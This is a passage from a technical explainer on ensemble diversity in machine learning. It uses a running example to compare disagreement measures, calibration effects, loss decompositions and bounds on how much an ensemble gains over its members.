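| 10 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Jensen-Shannon disagreement is more than 40 times as high on input 6 as on input 10. If every member were certain, the doubt term would be zero and Jensen-Shannon disagreement would equal the vote entropy, which is 0.64 for a two-to-one split. Inputs 6 and 8 come fairly close to 0.64. Together they account for 91% of the total Jensen-Shannon disagreement over the ten inputs, but only 44% of the total per-input disagreement.

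Input 9 has the highest possible label disagreement but scores only 0.08, because the members' individual predictions are so uncertain. Their average entropy is 1.297, and the entropy of their average prediction can't exceed 1.386, so the score can't exceed 0.089. The actual score is 93% of that maximum. On input 10 the maximum is 0.385, and the score is about 3% of it. Gillis and Trappenberg report this as a known criticism of the measure, since members whose predictions are spread out but distinct get a low score even though they disagree.

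On input 7, all three members assign 0.98 to the same wrong class, and the disagreement score is 0. The entropy of the average doesn't help identify the error either, because it is 0.119 on input 7 and 0.120 on inputs 1–5, where every member is confidently right.

Many papers call the doubt term aleatoric uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the data itself, and the conflict term epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more data could remove. They usually write the conflict term as a mutual information, because it equals the average information that a label drawn from a randomly chosen member's prediction gives about which member was chosen. The name "epistemic" overstates what the term measures. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance, and the two can differ greatly, as they do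 on input 7.

### Other ways to compare probabilities

Pairwise KL divergence skips the average and compares members directly. For members $i$ and $j$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(i)}\,\|\,p^{(j)}\big)=\sum_k p_k^{(i)}\ln\frac{p_k^{(i)}}{p_k^{(j)}}$$

The divergence between two members depends on the order in which they are compared. On input 6, the divergence of A from C is 3.98, and that of C from A is 2.85. The usual remedy is to average over both orders and all pairs.

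Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two members' probabilities, again averaged over pairs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals per-input disagreement when every member is certain. Another measure is the variance of the members' probabilities, either summed over all classes or taken for the true class only.

| Measure | Needs the correct label | Upper limit | Input 6 | Input 7 | Input 8 | Input 9 | Input 10 |
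|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon disagreement | no | $\ln M$ | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise KL divergence | no | none | 2.28 | 0 | 2.28 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Total variation | no | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Variance, summed over classes | no | below 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Variance of true-class probability | yes | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.005 |

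Of these measures, only the variance of the true-class probability requires the correct label. It is also the only one that is zero on input 9, because all three members give the true class a probability of 0.30 and differ only in how they divide the rest among the other classes.

Pairwise KL divergence has no upper limit, so one extreme probability can dominate it. If C gave the true class 0.0001 instead of 0.01 on input 6, and put the difference on class b, its prediction would hardly change for most purposes. Jensen-Shannon disagreement would rise only from 0.49 to 0.51, but pairwise KL divergence would rise from 2.28 to 3.69.

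Pairwise KL divergence on input 6 is 1.52 if the average over pairs also includes each member paired with itself, which contributes zero. Of this, 0.49 is Jensen-Shannon disagreement. The other 1.03 is the same quantity with the KL divergence taken from the average to each member instead. Only this reversed part can grow without limit.

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes replacing mutual information with pairwise KL divergence, on the grounds that the members' average is not necessarily the right reference point. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, pairwise KL divergence responds most strongly to differences between members but is also the least stable. They suggest computing Jensen-Shannon disagreement for each pair of members as a bounded compromise, but do not claim that it works best in practice.

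Measures with such different scales can give very different impressions of the same ensemble. In *LoMETab*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) built 32-member ensembles for tabular data and varied two settings that control how much the members differ. On a dataset called adult, pairwise KL divergence was below 0.001 at the lowest value of one setting, and members predicted different labels on at most about 1% of inputs. Across all settings, KL divergence varied by up to several orders of magnitude, but label disagreement rose only to about 5–6%.

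### How temperature changes the scores

Probability-based measures also depend on how confident the members are, which is easy to change after training. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all of a network's logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to 1:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

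A temperature above 1 makes predictions less confident and one below 1 makes them more confident. The order of the classes stays the same, so no member's predicted label changes, and neither does any measure that uses only those labels. Applying the same temperature to A, B and C gives these values of Jensen-Shannon disagreement:

| Temperature | Input 6 | Input 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
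| 1 (original) | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Even the ranking of the two inputs depends on the temperature. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability that each member assigns to its top class approaches 1, and the scores approach the vote entropies, 0.64 and 1.10.

Changing the temperature can change the ensemble's label even though it leaves each member's label the same. At a temperature of 0.25, the mean probability on input 9 is 0.233 for the true class and 0.256 for each of the others, so probability averaging now gets this input wrong. Calibrating the members this way can therefore change the accuracy of their average, though not the accuracy of any single network.

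With two classes there is a simple approximation that helps explain the effect. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) show that when the members' logits differ only slightly,

$$\mathrm{JS}\approx\tfrac12\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\sigma^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean probability of one class and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the members' logits. (Here a single logit describes each prediction, namely the log-odds of that class.) Doubling the temperature halves every logit and cuts $\sigma^2$ to a quarter, although $\bar p$ also moves towards one half and offsets some of the reduction. If one ensemble scores higher than another, its members may simply be more confident. A fair comparison calibrates the members of both in the same way first, or at least reports label disagreement alongside.

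### Does conflict add anything to the members' own doubt?

The same approximation suggests that conflict and doubt will be hard to separate. The factor $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is 0.25 when the average is undecided and 0.02 when it is 98% sure, so the same scatter in the logits counts about 13 times as much on the undecided input. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) computed both parts of the entropy split for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a rank correlation between the two parts of 0.78 to 0.99 for every method, including deep ensembles.

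This matters because a popular argument for ensembles is that training forces the members to agree on inputs like those in the training data, but not on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement should then indicate that an input is unfamiliar, in a way that no single network can.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. They trained ten kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and three on ImageNet, mostly with five networks each. They ran each ensemble on its normal test set and on shifted sets with the same classes, which were either new collections of similar photographs or images with added blur, fog or noise.

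If the argument is right, shifted inputs should show more conflict than familiar ones *at the same level of doubt inside the members*. Abe and colleagues measured conflict both by Jensen-Shannon disagreement and by the variance summed over classes, which has a split of its own:

$$1-\sum_k\bar p_k^2=\text{variance}+\frac1M\sum_m\Big(1-\sum_k\big(p_k^{(m)}\big)^2\Big)$$

For each dataset they fitted a curve that gives the expected conflict for any level of member doubt, and compared the curves.

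Conflict was higher on shifted data without this adjustment, as earlier studies had found, but the curves for familiar and shifted data nearly coincided once it was made. In their main examples, the areas under the two curves differed by about 1%. They also pooled the familiar and shifted inputs, shuffled them 100 times and refitted the curves. In many cases, the real difference was no larger than chance would produce. Almost all of the extra conflict on shifted data came from the members' lower confidence there.

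There were exceptions, such as one architecture on images with the heaviest noise, but they followed no consistent pattern across models and datasets. The result also isn't mathematically guaranteed. When Abe and colleagues ran the same comparison on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can compute its own uncertainty exactly, its uncertainty was clearly higher away from the training data even after the adjustment.

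They also asked whether disagreement between members identifies inputs where an ensemble has an advantage that a single network lacks. They compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of similar accuracy, and measured how much each improved on a single small network for each input. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Some correlation is unavoidable because both improvements are measured against the same small network, whose worst predictions leave the most room to improve. But the correlation was about as high as between two ensembles or between two larger networks, so the ensemble did not seem to help on different inputs than the larger network did.

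All these shifted images belonged to classes the networks were trained on. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used images from other classes instead. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and measured each method by AUROC, which is how often a random image from outside those classes scores higher than a random image from within them. Averaged over nine datasets of outside images, AUROC was 83.5% for conflict, 88.1% for the members' average entropy and 86.0% for a single network's entropy.

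Conflict did badly here for the same reason that it is low on input 9. The members' predictions were very uncertain for most unfamiliar images, which limited how high conflict could be. The exception was a dataset chosen to contain images that make a network wrongly confident, where conflict did best. This suggests that conflict is most informative when each member's prediction has little uncertainty.

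How these measures compare also depends on how the members were trained. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) compared total variation with the entropy of the average for detecting images from new classes. For ordinary ensembles, the two measures had similar average AUROCs, 0.86 and 0.87. For members trained to disagree on unfamiliar images, total variation reached 0.94 and entropy 0.77. That training used an unlabelled batch containing some of the new classes, and ordinary deep ensembles are not trained on such data.

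### Ranking likely errors

Spotting mistakes is a different task from spotting unfamiliar inputs. Bernardino and Aparicio consider a team that can check only a small share of a classifier's decisions, for example on whether videos are fake. They ask whether the team would find more errors by checking the decisions with the highest conflict or those with the highest total entropy. Total entropy includes both conflict and each member's own uncertainty, so the comparison tests whether leaving out that uncertainty helps.

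Bernardino and Aparicio used simulated data with two classes. Each member's logit was the sum of a signal pointing to the correct class, an ambiguity shared by all members, and noise of its own. In 40% of cases, the members' own noise was up to six times as large as in the rest. They tried 40 combinations of noise and ensemble size (3 to 50 members) and ran each 200 times. The labels came from probability averaging and stayed fixed, so only the order of the queue changed.

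When the team could check 10% of cases, ranking by conflict caught fewer errors than ranking by entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Most errors of the members' average occur when it is close to undecided, and entropy ranks those cases first. Conflict also ranks highly cases where the members' logits are scattered but the average is clearly on one side and usually right. The best score combining entropy with a separate measure of scatter beat entropy alone by at most 3.7 percentage points.

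More members made conflict less useful, even though they made it easier to measure. At the highest noise ratio, the loss from ranking by conflict grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty. Bernardino and Aparicio prove a related result for logit averaging in the same model. For a given average logit, knowing how much the members scatter can change the probability of an error by at most

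$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

where $\tau_1^2$ and $\tau_0^2$ are the variances of the members' own noise in noisy and ordinary cases, and $s^2$ is the variance of the shared ambiguity. The members' own noise increasingly cancels out in a larger average, so it matters less whether a case was noisy. In their simulations with a noise ratio of three, the limit is 22 percentage points for three members and 1.3 for fifty.

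The simulations did not include a trained detector, but a medical study made nearly the same comparison on real images. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) used five calibrated networks to classify 5,000 ultrasound images as benign or malignant. Uncertainty based on the highest class probability ranked the errors better than conflict did. This agrees with the simulations, because with two classes, ranking by the highest mean probability gives the same order as ranking by total entropy.

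The running example shows the opposite pattern. Probability averaging is wrong on inputs 7 and 8. Conflict ranks input 8 first for review, while total entropy ranks it fourth, behind inputs 9, 10 and 6, which the ensemble gets right. The results differ because mistakes in the simulations mostly come from averages near the boundary between the classes, while on input 8 two members are confidently wrong and the third contradicts them. How well conflict ranks errors therefore depends on how common cases like input 8 are. Input 7 ranks last by total entropy and ties for last by conflict, so a reviewer using either score would be unlikely to check it.

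## How disagreement becomes a gain in accuracy

Label disagreement and Jensen-Shannon disagreement describe how much members differ, but neither equals the amount by which an ensemble improves on its members. In one setting, a measure of disagreement does equal the improvement. The members predict a number, such as a house price, the ensemble predicts their mean, and the loss is the squared error. For predictions $f_1,\dots,f_M$ with mean $\bar f$ and a true value $y$, the relevant identity comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*:

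$$\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble's loss}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(f_m-y)^2}_{\text{members' average loss}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The ambiguity is the variance of the members' predictions. It is never negative, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than the members' average loss.

To prove the identity, split each member's error into its distance from the mean and the error of the mean:

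$$f_m-y=(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives $(f_m-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-y)^2+2(f_m-\bar f)(\bar f-y)$. Averaging over the members eliminates the last term, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The average loss therefore equals the ambiguity plus the ensemble's loss, which is the identity rearranged.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two members predict 8 and 14. Their losses are 4 and 16, an average of 10. The mean prediction is 11, with a loss of 1, and the ambiguity is 9. If they predict 12 and 18 instead, the ambiguity is still 9, so averaging the predictions still removes 9 from the average loss. But the average loss is now 34, so the ensemble's loss is 25, while the first member's is 4. The identity guarantees an improvement over the average member, but the best member may still be far better than the ensemble.

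Since the ambiguity doesn't contain $y$, it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Krogh and Vedelsby estimated an ensemble's error on new data by combining the ambiguity with cross-validation, which tests models on data held out from their training.

### Matching the combining rule to the loss

Wood and colleagues note that people often wrongly cite this identity as the reason all ensembles work. It requires both the squared error and the plain mean. For example, three members that predict 0, 0 and 3 when the truth is 3 have an average squared error of 6. Their mean is 1, with a squared error of 4, but their median is 0, with a squared error of 9, which is worse than the members' average.

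They showed how to get a similar identity for other losses. Let $\ell(a,b)$ be the loss of predicting $b$ when the truth is $a$, let $q_m$ be the prediction of member $m$, and let $q_*$ be the ensemble's prediction. Then

$$\ell(y,q_*)=\frac1M\sum_m\ell(y,q_m)-\frac1M\sum_m\ell(q_*,q_m)$$

provided that $q_*$ is the prediction that makes the last term as small as possible. This term is the members' average loss if the ensemble's prediction were the truth, and it doesn't involve the real label.

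The loss therefore determines the combining rule. For squared error, the required $q_*$ is the mean. For log loss it is the normalised geometric mean, which means averaging the members' logits rather than their probabilities. Wood and colleagues claim only that the matching rule makes the gain equal to a pure measure of disagreement, not that it performs better. Their identity covers Bregman divergences, a large family of losses that includes squared error and the KL divergence. In 2023 they wrote that it was still an open question exactly which losses allow this kind of decomposition.

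Averaging the members' logits never gives a higher log loss than the members' average. Let $g_k$ be the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for class $k$. Its logarithm is the average of their log probabilities, so $-\ln g_k$ is the members' average log loss if $k$ is the true class. Averaging the logits gives class $k$ the probability $g_k/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the $g_k$ over all classes. The ensemble's log loss is therefore the members' average plus $\ln Z$. Since $Z$ is at most 1, this reduces the loss by $-\ln Z$, whichever class is correct.

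### Bias, variance and diversity

The identity above applies to one set of trained members. Wood and colleagues also asked what happens on average if someone trains the whole ensemble again and again, with new training data or new random starting weights. They found that

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}$$

Noise is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. A member's bias is the loss of its central prediction over all retrainings, measured against the best possible prediction. Its variance measures how far the retrained versions scatter around that central prediction. Diversity is the disagreement term from the identity, averaged over retrainings.

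Their experiments show how average bias, average variance and diversity trade off. In an ensemble of bagged regression trees that predicted Californian house prices, adding trees left the average bias and variance unchanged, and the whole improvement came from higher diversity. Keeping ten trees and letting each grow deeper changed all three. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, neural networks with 20 hidden units were clearly more diverse than networks with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members had much lower average bias and variance.

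More diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay the same. This is an argument against trying to maximise diversity, although experiments are needed to show what happens when training deliberately encourages it.

If all members use the same architecture and training procedure, and the combining rule matches the loss, the ensemble has the same bias as its members. Diversity then cancels only variance, so it can't exceed the members' average variance. An error that the members make on every retraining remains in the ensemble. Members with different architectures or training procedures can have different central predictions, and combining them can also reduce the bias.

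### When the gain depends on the correct label

Most deep ensembles average probabilities, but people usually score them by log loss, so the rule and the loss do not match. The ensemble's log loss is still never higher than the members' average. The difference between the two is the Jensen gap, named after Jensen's inequality, by which the loss of an average is at most the average loss whenever the loss function is convex (curved upwards). For log loss with true class $y$, Wood and colleagues give it as

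$$\text{Jensen gap}=\ln\frac{\bar p_y}{g_y}$$

This gain is the logarithm of the plain mean of the true-class probabilities divided by their geometric mean. The plain mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the gain is never negative. But it depends only on the probabilities of the true class, so the same predictions can give different gains for different labels.

Suppose one member predicts probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for classes a, b and c, and another predicts 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

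| True class | Members' average log loss | Gain from averaging probabilities | Gain from averaging logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.26 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| b | 1.26 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| c | 2.30 | 0 | 0.41 |

The members disagree sharply about a and b, but both give c a probability of 0.1, so their average does too. If c is correct, averaging probabilities gains nothing from the disagreement. Averaging logits raises the probability of c to 0.15, because the geometric mean lowers the probabilities of the two disputed classes. When a or b is correct, averaging logits gains less than averaging probabilities.

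The same label-dependent term replaces diversity in the decomposition over retrainings, and Wood and colleagues call it "dependency" to distinguish it from diversity. They also address a concern from earlier work that averaging probabilities could increase an ensemble's bias. It can, but variance always falls by more than bias rises, so the ensemble's expected loss still doesn't exceed its members' average.

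The expected Jensen gap can be computed without labels if one assumes that the ensemble's probabilities are correct. Weighting the gap for each possible label by $\bar p_k$ and summing gives the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to the members' predictions. The assumption fails wherever the ensemble is confidently wrong.

For the Brier score, the gain from averaging probabilities doesn't depend on the label. This score is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the right answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Applying the Krogh-Vedelsby identity to each class shows that the gain is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. In the running example, averaging lowers the Brier score by 0.37 on both input 6 (from 0.66 to 0.29) and input 8 (from 1.30 to 0.93). The predicted label is right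 on input 6 and wrong on input 8, so equal gains in the Brier score can accompany opposite results for accuracy.

Error rates have no label-free identity of this kind. Wood and colleagues prove that for 0/1 loss, the gain over the average member must depend on the label under *any* combining rule. A single split vote is enough to see why. Suppose there are two classes and three members predict a, a and b. If the ensemble predicts a, there are two possibilities:

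- If a is correct, the members' average error is 1/3 and the ensemble's is 0, a gain of 1/3.
- If b is correct, the members' average error is 2/3 and the ensemble's is 1, a loss of 1/3.

An ensemble that predicts b instead would lose 2/3 in the first case and gain 2/3 in the second. The members' predictions are the same in both cases, so no function of those predictions alone can determine the gain.

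So no label-free diversity score can measure the gain in accuracy input by input. Such a score can still be useful over a whole test set. If the majority is right on most inputs where the vote is split, then more disagreement at a given average error rate will usually mean a larger gain. But that condition can only be checked with labelled data, and it may not hold on harder or unfamiliar inputs.

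With two classes, unlabelled predictions do determine the *size* of the vote's effect. Stapenhurst and Brown, in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Non-Stationary Learning*, show that the difference between the vote's error and the members' average error on one input is always

$$\pm\tfrac12\,(1-|m|)$$

where $|m|$ is the difference between the two classes' shares of the votes. For a two-to-one split, $|m|$ is 1/3 and the effect is 1/3. Only the sign depends on the label. It is a gain if the majority is right and a loss if the majority is wrong.

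### Good and bad diversity in a vote

Adding up these gains and losses separately over a test set gives a split of the vote's error rate, due to Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*. Good diversity consists of wrong votes that a right majority overrules. Bad diversity consists of right votes that are wasted because the majority is wrong. If $w_x$ of the $M$ members are wrong on input $x$, and $\bar E$ is the members' average error rate, then

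$$E_{\text{vote}}=\bar E-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{vote right}}\frac{w_x}{M}}_{\text{good diversity}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{vote wrong}}\frac{M-w_x}{M}}_{\text{bad diversity}}$$

The formula follows from considering each input separately. If the vote is right, its error is 0, which equals the share of members that are wrong minus that same share. If the vote is wrong, its error is 1, which equals the share of members that are wrong plus the share that are right.

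In the running example the members' average error rate is 0.333. The vote is right on inputs 6 and 10 although C is wrong there, which contributes two overruled wrong votes out of 30, or 0.067. It is wrong on input 8 although C is right, which wastes one right vote out of 30, or 0.033. On all other inputs, the members are either all right or all wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore

$$0.333-0.067+0.033=0.300$$

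Half of what the vote gains from disagreement on inputs 6 and 10, it loses again on input 8.

Brown and Kuncheva derived the split for two classes and an odd number of members, and first wrote it in terms of how often members disagree with the vote. With more classes, the split requires counting right and wrong votes as above. On input 9, the three members choose three different wrong labels, so two of them disagree with whichever label wins the tie. Neither of those two votes was right, so treating them as wasted right votes would wrongly raise the calculated error rate to 0.367.

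The split also shows how much the vote's error rate can vary when the members' accuracy is fixed. Suppose three members are each right on 60% of inputs. In the best case, exactly two are right on 90% of inputs and none on the remaining 10%. Good diversity is then 0.3 and bad diversity is 0, so the vote's error rate is 0.1. In the worst case, exactly one is right on 60% of inputs and all three are right on the other 40%. Good diversity is then 0 and bad diversity is 0.2, so the error rate is 0.6.

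The range of possible error rates for a majority vote widens as members are added. Five members with 60% accuracy could in principle produce a vote that is never wrong, or one that is wrong on two thirds of inputs. As the ensemble grows, the vote's worst-case error rate approaches twice the members' average error rate.

Brown and Kuncheva ran a simulation to see where ensembles fall within such a range. They divided a square into two classes in a tilted checkerboard pattern and drew random straight lines as classifiers, labelling the sides of each line so that the classifier did better than chance. One pool contained 2,000 such classifiers, and another contained the most accurate 2,000 out of 8,000. They sampled ensembles of up to 1,001 members from each pool, 50 for each size.

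Ensembles of three members varied widely in both good and bad diversity, especially those from the less accurate pool, and some had more bad diversity than good, while ensembles of 1,001 differed little from one another. Voting improved more on the average member in the less accurate pool, but the more accurate pool still produced the lower final error rate. Brown and Kuncheva suggested that an algorithm might increase good diversity while limiting bad diversity, but they did not yet see a straightforward way to use this distinction to build ensembles.

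### Comparing disagreement with the error rate

Good and bad diversity describe an ensemble that someone has already trained and tested. A more practical question is whether a few trained models can indicate if a larger ensemble would be worthwhile. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, address it with two ratios. The ensemble improvement rate is the share of the members' average error that voting removes:

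$$\mathrm{EIR}=\frac{\bar E-E_{\text{vote}}}{\bar E}$$

The disagreement-error ratio is

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{D}{\bar E}$$

where $D$ is the disagreement rate. They define $D$ by drawing two members independently, so the same member can come up twice and agree with itself. With three members this happens in three of nine possible draws. In the running example it lowers the disagreement rate from 0.30 to 0.20. The disagreement-error ratio is then $0.20/0.333=0.6$, and the improvement rate is $0.033/0.333=0.1$.

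Their results need a condition that rules out ensembles like the worst case above. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on an input. An ensemble is *competent* if, for every $t$ from 0 to 1/2, inputs with $W$ in $[t, 1/2)$ are at least as common as inputs with $W$ in $[1/2, 1-t]$. Roughly, a narrow majority of members must be right at least as often as an equally narrow majority is wrong. The running example satisfies this because it has two inputs on which one of the three members is wrong and only one input on which two are wrong.

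Theisen and colleagues prove that the vote of a competent ensemble is never worse than its average member. In Brown and Kuncheva's terms, competence ensures that good diversity is at least as large as bad diversity. For a competent ensemble and $C$ classes, they also prove that

$$\mathrm{DER}\;\ge\;\mathrm{EIR}\;\ge\;\frac{2(C-1)}{C}\,\mathrm{DER}-\frac{3C-4}{C}$$

The upper bound holds because voting can correct a member only on inputs where the member's label differs from the vote. The improvement is therefore at most the rate at which members differ from the vote. A random member differs from the vote no more often than it differs from another random member, because the vote is the most popular label. So the improvement is at most $D$, and dividing by $\bar E$ gives the bound.

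The lower bound is easiest to follow with two classes. For a competent ensemble, the vote's error rate is at most twice the probability that two randomly drawn members are both wrong. With two classes, two members disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so twice the average error rate equals the disagreement rate plus twice the probability that both are wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most $2\bar E-D$, and the improvement rate is at least $\mathrm{DER}-1$.

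If the ratio is well below 1, the upper bound rules out a large improvement from ensembling. The lower bound guarantees an improvement only when the ratio is above 1 for two classes, 1.33 for four and 1.44 for ten. In the running example the lower bound is $1.5\times0.6-2=-1.1$, which adds nothing because competence already guarantees an improvement rate of at least 0. The bounds therefore allow any value from 0 to 0.6. The actual value is only 0.1 because a third of the disagreement comes from input 9, where no member is right, and because the vote is wrong on input 8.

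### Do the two ratios move together in practice?

Theisen and colleagues tested the theory on images, film reviews, chemical toxicity data, thyroid diagnoses and several language tasks. Their ensembles included random forests, deep ensembles and networks sampled by Bayesian methods, which draw many plausible settings of the weights instead of looking for a single best one. Competence held in almost every case but failed slightly on two of the language tasks, possibly because the test sets were small.

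In eight settings, they varied the size of the members and compared the two ratios. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six settings and about 0.8 in the other two, which both used the thyroid data. These correlations look much stronger than those Kuncheva and Whitaker found on real data, and they support Lim and Durrant's conclusion that diversity becomes informative once accuracy is taken into account.

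However, both ratios have the average error rate as their denominator, so they would tend to rise and fall together somewhat anyway. The fitted lines also differed between types of model, even on the same data, and the theory doesn't explain why. A ratio measured for one type of model therefore doesn't give a precise forecast for another.

The paper's most practical finding concerns *interpolating* models, which make no errors on their training data. Large modern networks are often interpolating. For simple classifiers built on random features, both ratios were highest at about the size where the members could just fit the training data, then fell as the members grew larger. For big enough members, the disagreement-error ratio dropped below 1.

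Deep ensembles behaved similarly. Theisen and colleagues trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of network width and batch size (the number of examples per training step). Every ensemble with a disagreement-error ratio below 1 consisted of networks that fit their training data perfectly, and the ratio sometimes fell sharply just past the point where perfect fitting began. Ensembles of 25 BERT language models, which are very large relative to the datasets used to fine-tune them, had ratios below 1 and low improvement rates on every language task. The Bayesian ensembles, which did not fit their training data perfectly, had ratios above 1 and large improvements.

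Random forests were the exception. Like networks, their trees can fit their training data perfectly, but they stop growing once they do because another split would have nothing left to separate. Both ratios rose until that point and then stayed constant. Trees therefore never grow larger than they need to be, which is when networks start to agree more. This may help explain why ensembles of trees are so popular.

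The improvement rate is relative to the members' own error, and members with a high error rate leave more error for the ensemble to remove. Small networks can therefore have a higher improvement rate without making a better ensemble. In the MNIST experiment by Wood and colleagues, the ensemble of larger networks was less diverse but still performed better.

### Does beating the average member explain anything?

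All of these results compare the ensemble with its average member. Wang and Wang (2025) object in *Agree to Disagree* that this comparison has no practical meaning, because an average loss isn't a model that anyone can deploy. The real alternative to an ensemble is one of its members, preferably the best. They also argue that the Jensen gap can't explain why deep ensembles usually beat *every* member, since Jensen's inequality holds for any group of models, including a good one combined with several bad ones.

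Looking at single inputs can't explain how an ensemble gets a lower log loss than all its members. On one input, the average of the members' probabilities for the true class can't exceed the highest of them, so the member with the highest probability has a log loss at least as low as the ensemble's. The ensemble can only beat all its members over a whole test set, where different members are best on different inputs.

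Wang and Wang's explanation is that networks trained in the same way are equivalent in distribution. The probabilities a network assigns to the true class across a test set, ignoring which input each one belongs to, have nearly the same distribution for every network. The networks differ only in which inputs receive the high and low values. To test this, they trained 100 networks for each of ten designs on each of three image datasets, 3,000 networks in total. For one group of 100 networks with the same design and dataset, they compared all 4,950 pairs on 1,000 test images. A standard statistical test found no significant difference between the distributions for almost all pairs. They used only 1,000 images because with enough data the test would also detect differences too small to matter.

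They prove that the ensemble's loss is no higher than any single member's, using this property and the simplifying assumption that each network gives the true class a probability of either 0 or 1.

The objection is correct as a point of logic, since an improvement over the average doesn't by itself imply an improvement over the best. But it doesn't show that the Jensen gap is irrelevant. Over a whole test set, the ensemble beats its best member exactly when

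$$\text{gain over the average member}>\text{average loss}-\text{best member's loss}$$

The same arithmetic applies to error rates. In the running example, the vote's error rate is 0.033 lower than the average member's. A and B are also 0.033 better than average, so the vote only matches them. Probability averaging improves on the average member by 0.133 and beats every member.

If all members have the same distribution of true-class probabilities, they also have the same loss, as Wang and Wang prove. The right-hand side is then zero, and beating the average member means beating every member, so any positive Jensen gap is enough. Their printed proof uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction at one step, but the theorem is still true because it follows directly from equal losses and Jensen's inequality. Their formula for the improvement in the Brier score is the Jensen gap averaged over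 inputs.

Deep ensembles beat all their members because the members are about equally good, so each member's accuracy is close to the average, and because they differ on individual inputs. When members are unequal, as in an ensemble of different architectures, the ensemble beats its best member only if the gain from disagreement exceeds that member's lead over the average.

Wang and Wang also consider the Jensen gap irrelevant to the observation that larger ensembles do better, and here their own results point the other way. They use a version of the Brier score that counts only the true class, $(1-p_y)^2$. For members trained independently in the same way, the expected loss of an ensemble of $M$ members is

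$$L_M=L_\infty+\frac{V}{M}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true-class probability across such networks, averaged over inputs, and $L_\infty$ is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. A single network has a loss of $L_\infty+V$, so the expected Jensen gap for $M$ members is $V(1-1/M)$. It grows with the size of the ensemble. Two members achieve half of the possible improvement, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. In their experiments with up to 100 networks, the measured losses followed this curve almost exactly.

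Because the members are so similar overall, two of them are enough to estimate $L_\infty$. The estimate amounts to multiplying the two networks' shortfalls on each input and averaging over the test set:

$$L_\infty\approx\frac1N\sum_x\big(1-p_y^{(1)}\big)\big(1-p_y^{(2)}\big)$$

An ensemble's loss can be estimated from pairs of its networks by multiplying the probabilities that the two networks give to wrong classes on each input, then summing these products over the inputs. An input on which both networks give the true class only 0.01 adds 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, to the sum. If one of them gives it 0.90 instead, the input adds only about 0.10. Wang and Wang checked this estimate with every pair from their groups of 100 networks, and it came close to the loss of the full ensembles.

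## Why disagreement on confidently wrong inputs matters

When an ensemble averages probabilities, a few inputs can supply nearly all of its gain in log loss. On an input with true class $y$, the gain is the label-dependent Jensen gap of Wood and colleagues, which compares the arithmetic mean of the members' true-class probabilities with their geometric mean:

$$\text{gain}=\ln\frac{\frac1M\sum_m p_y^{(m)}}{\left(\prod_m p_y^{(m)}\right)^{1/M}}$$

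The gain depends only on the ratios between the members' true-class probabilities, because multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged. With three members, the gain is at most 0.06 if the highest of these probabilities is twice the lowest, 0.62 if it is ten times the lowest, and 1.92 if it is 90 times the lowest. Since no probability exceeds 1, a ratio of 90 requires a member that gives the true class a probability of about 0.01 or less. A large gain therefore requires one member that gives the true class a very low probability and another that gives it a probability many times higher.

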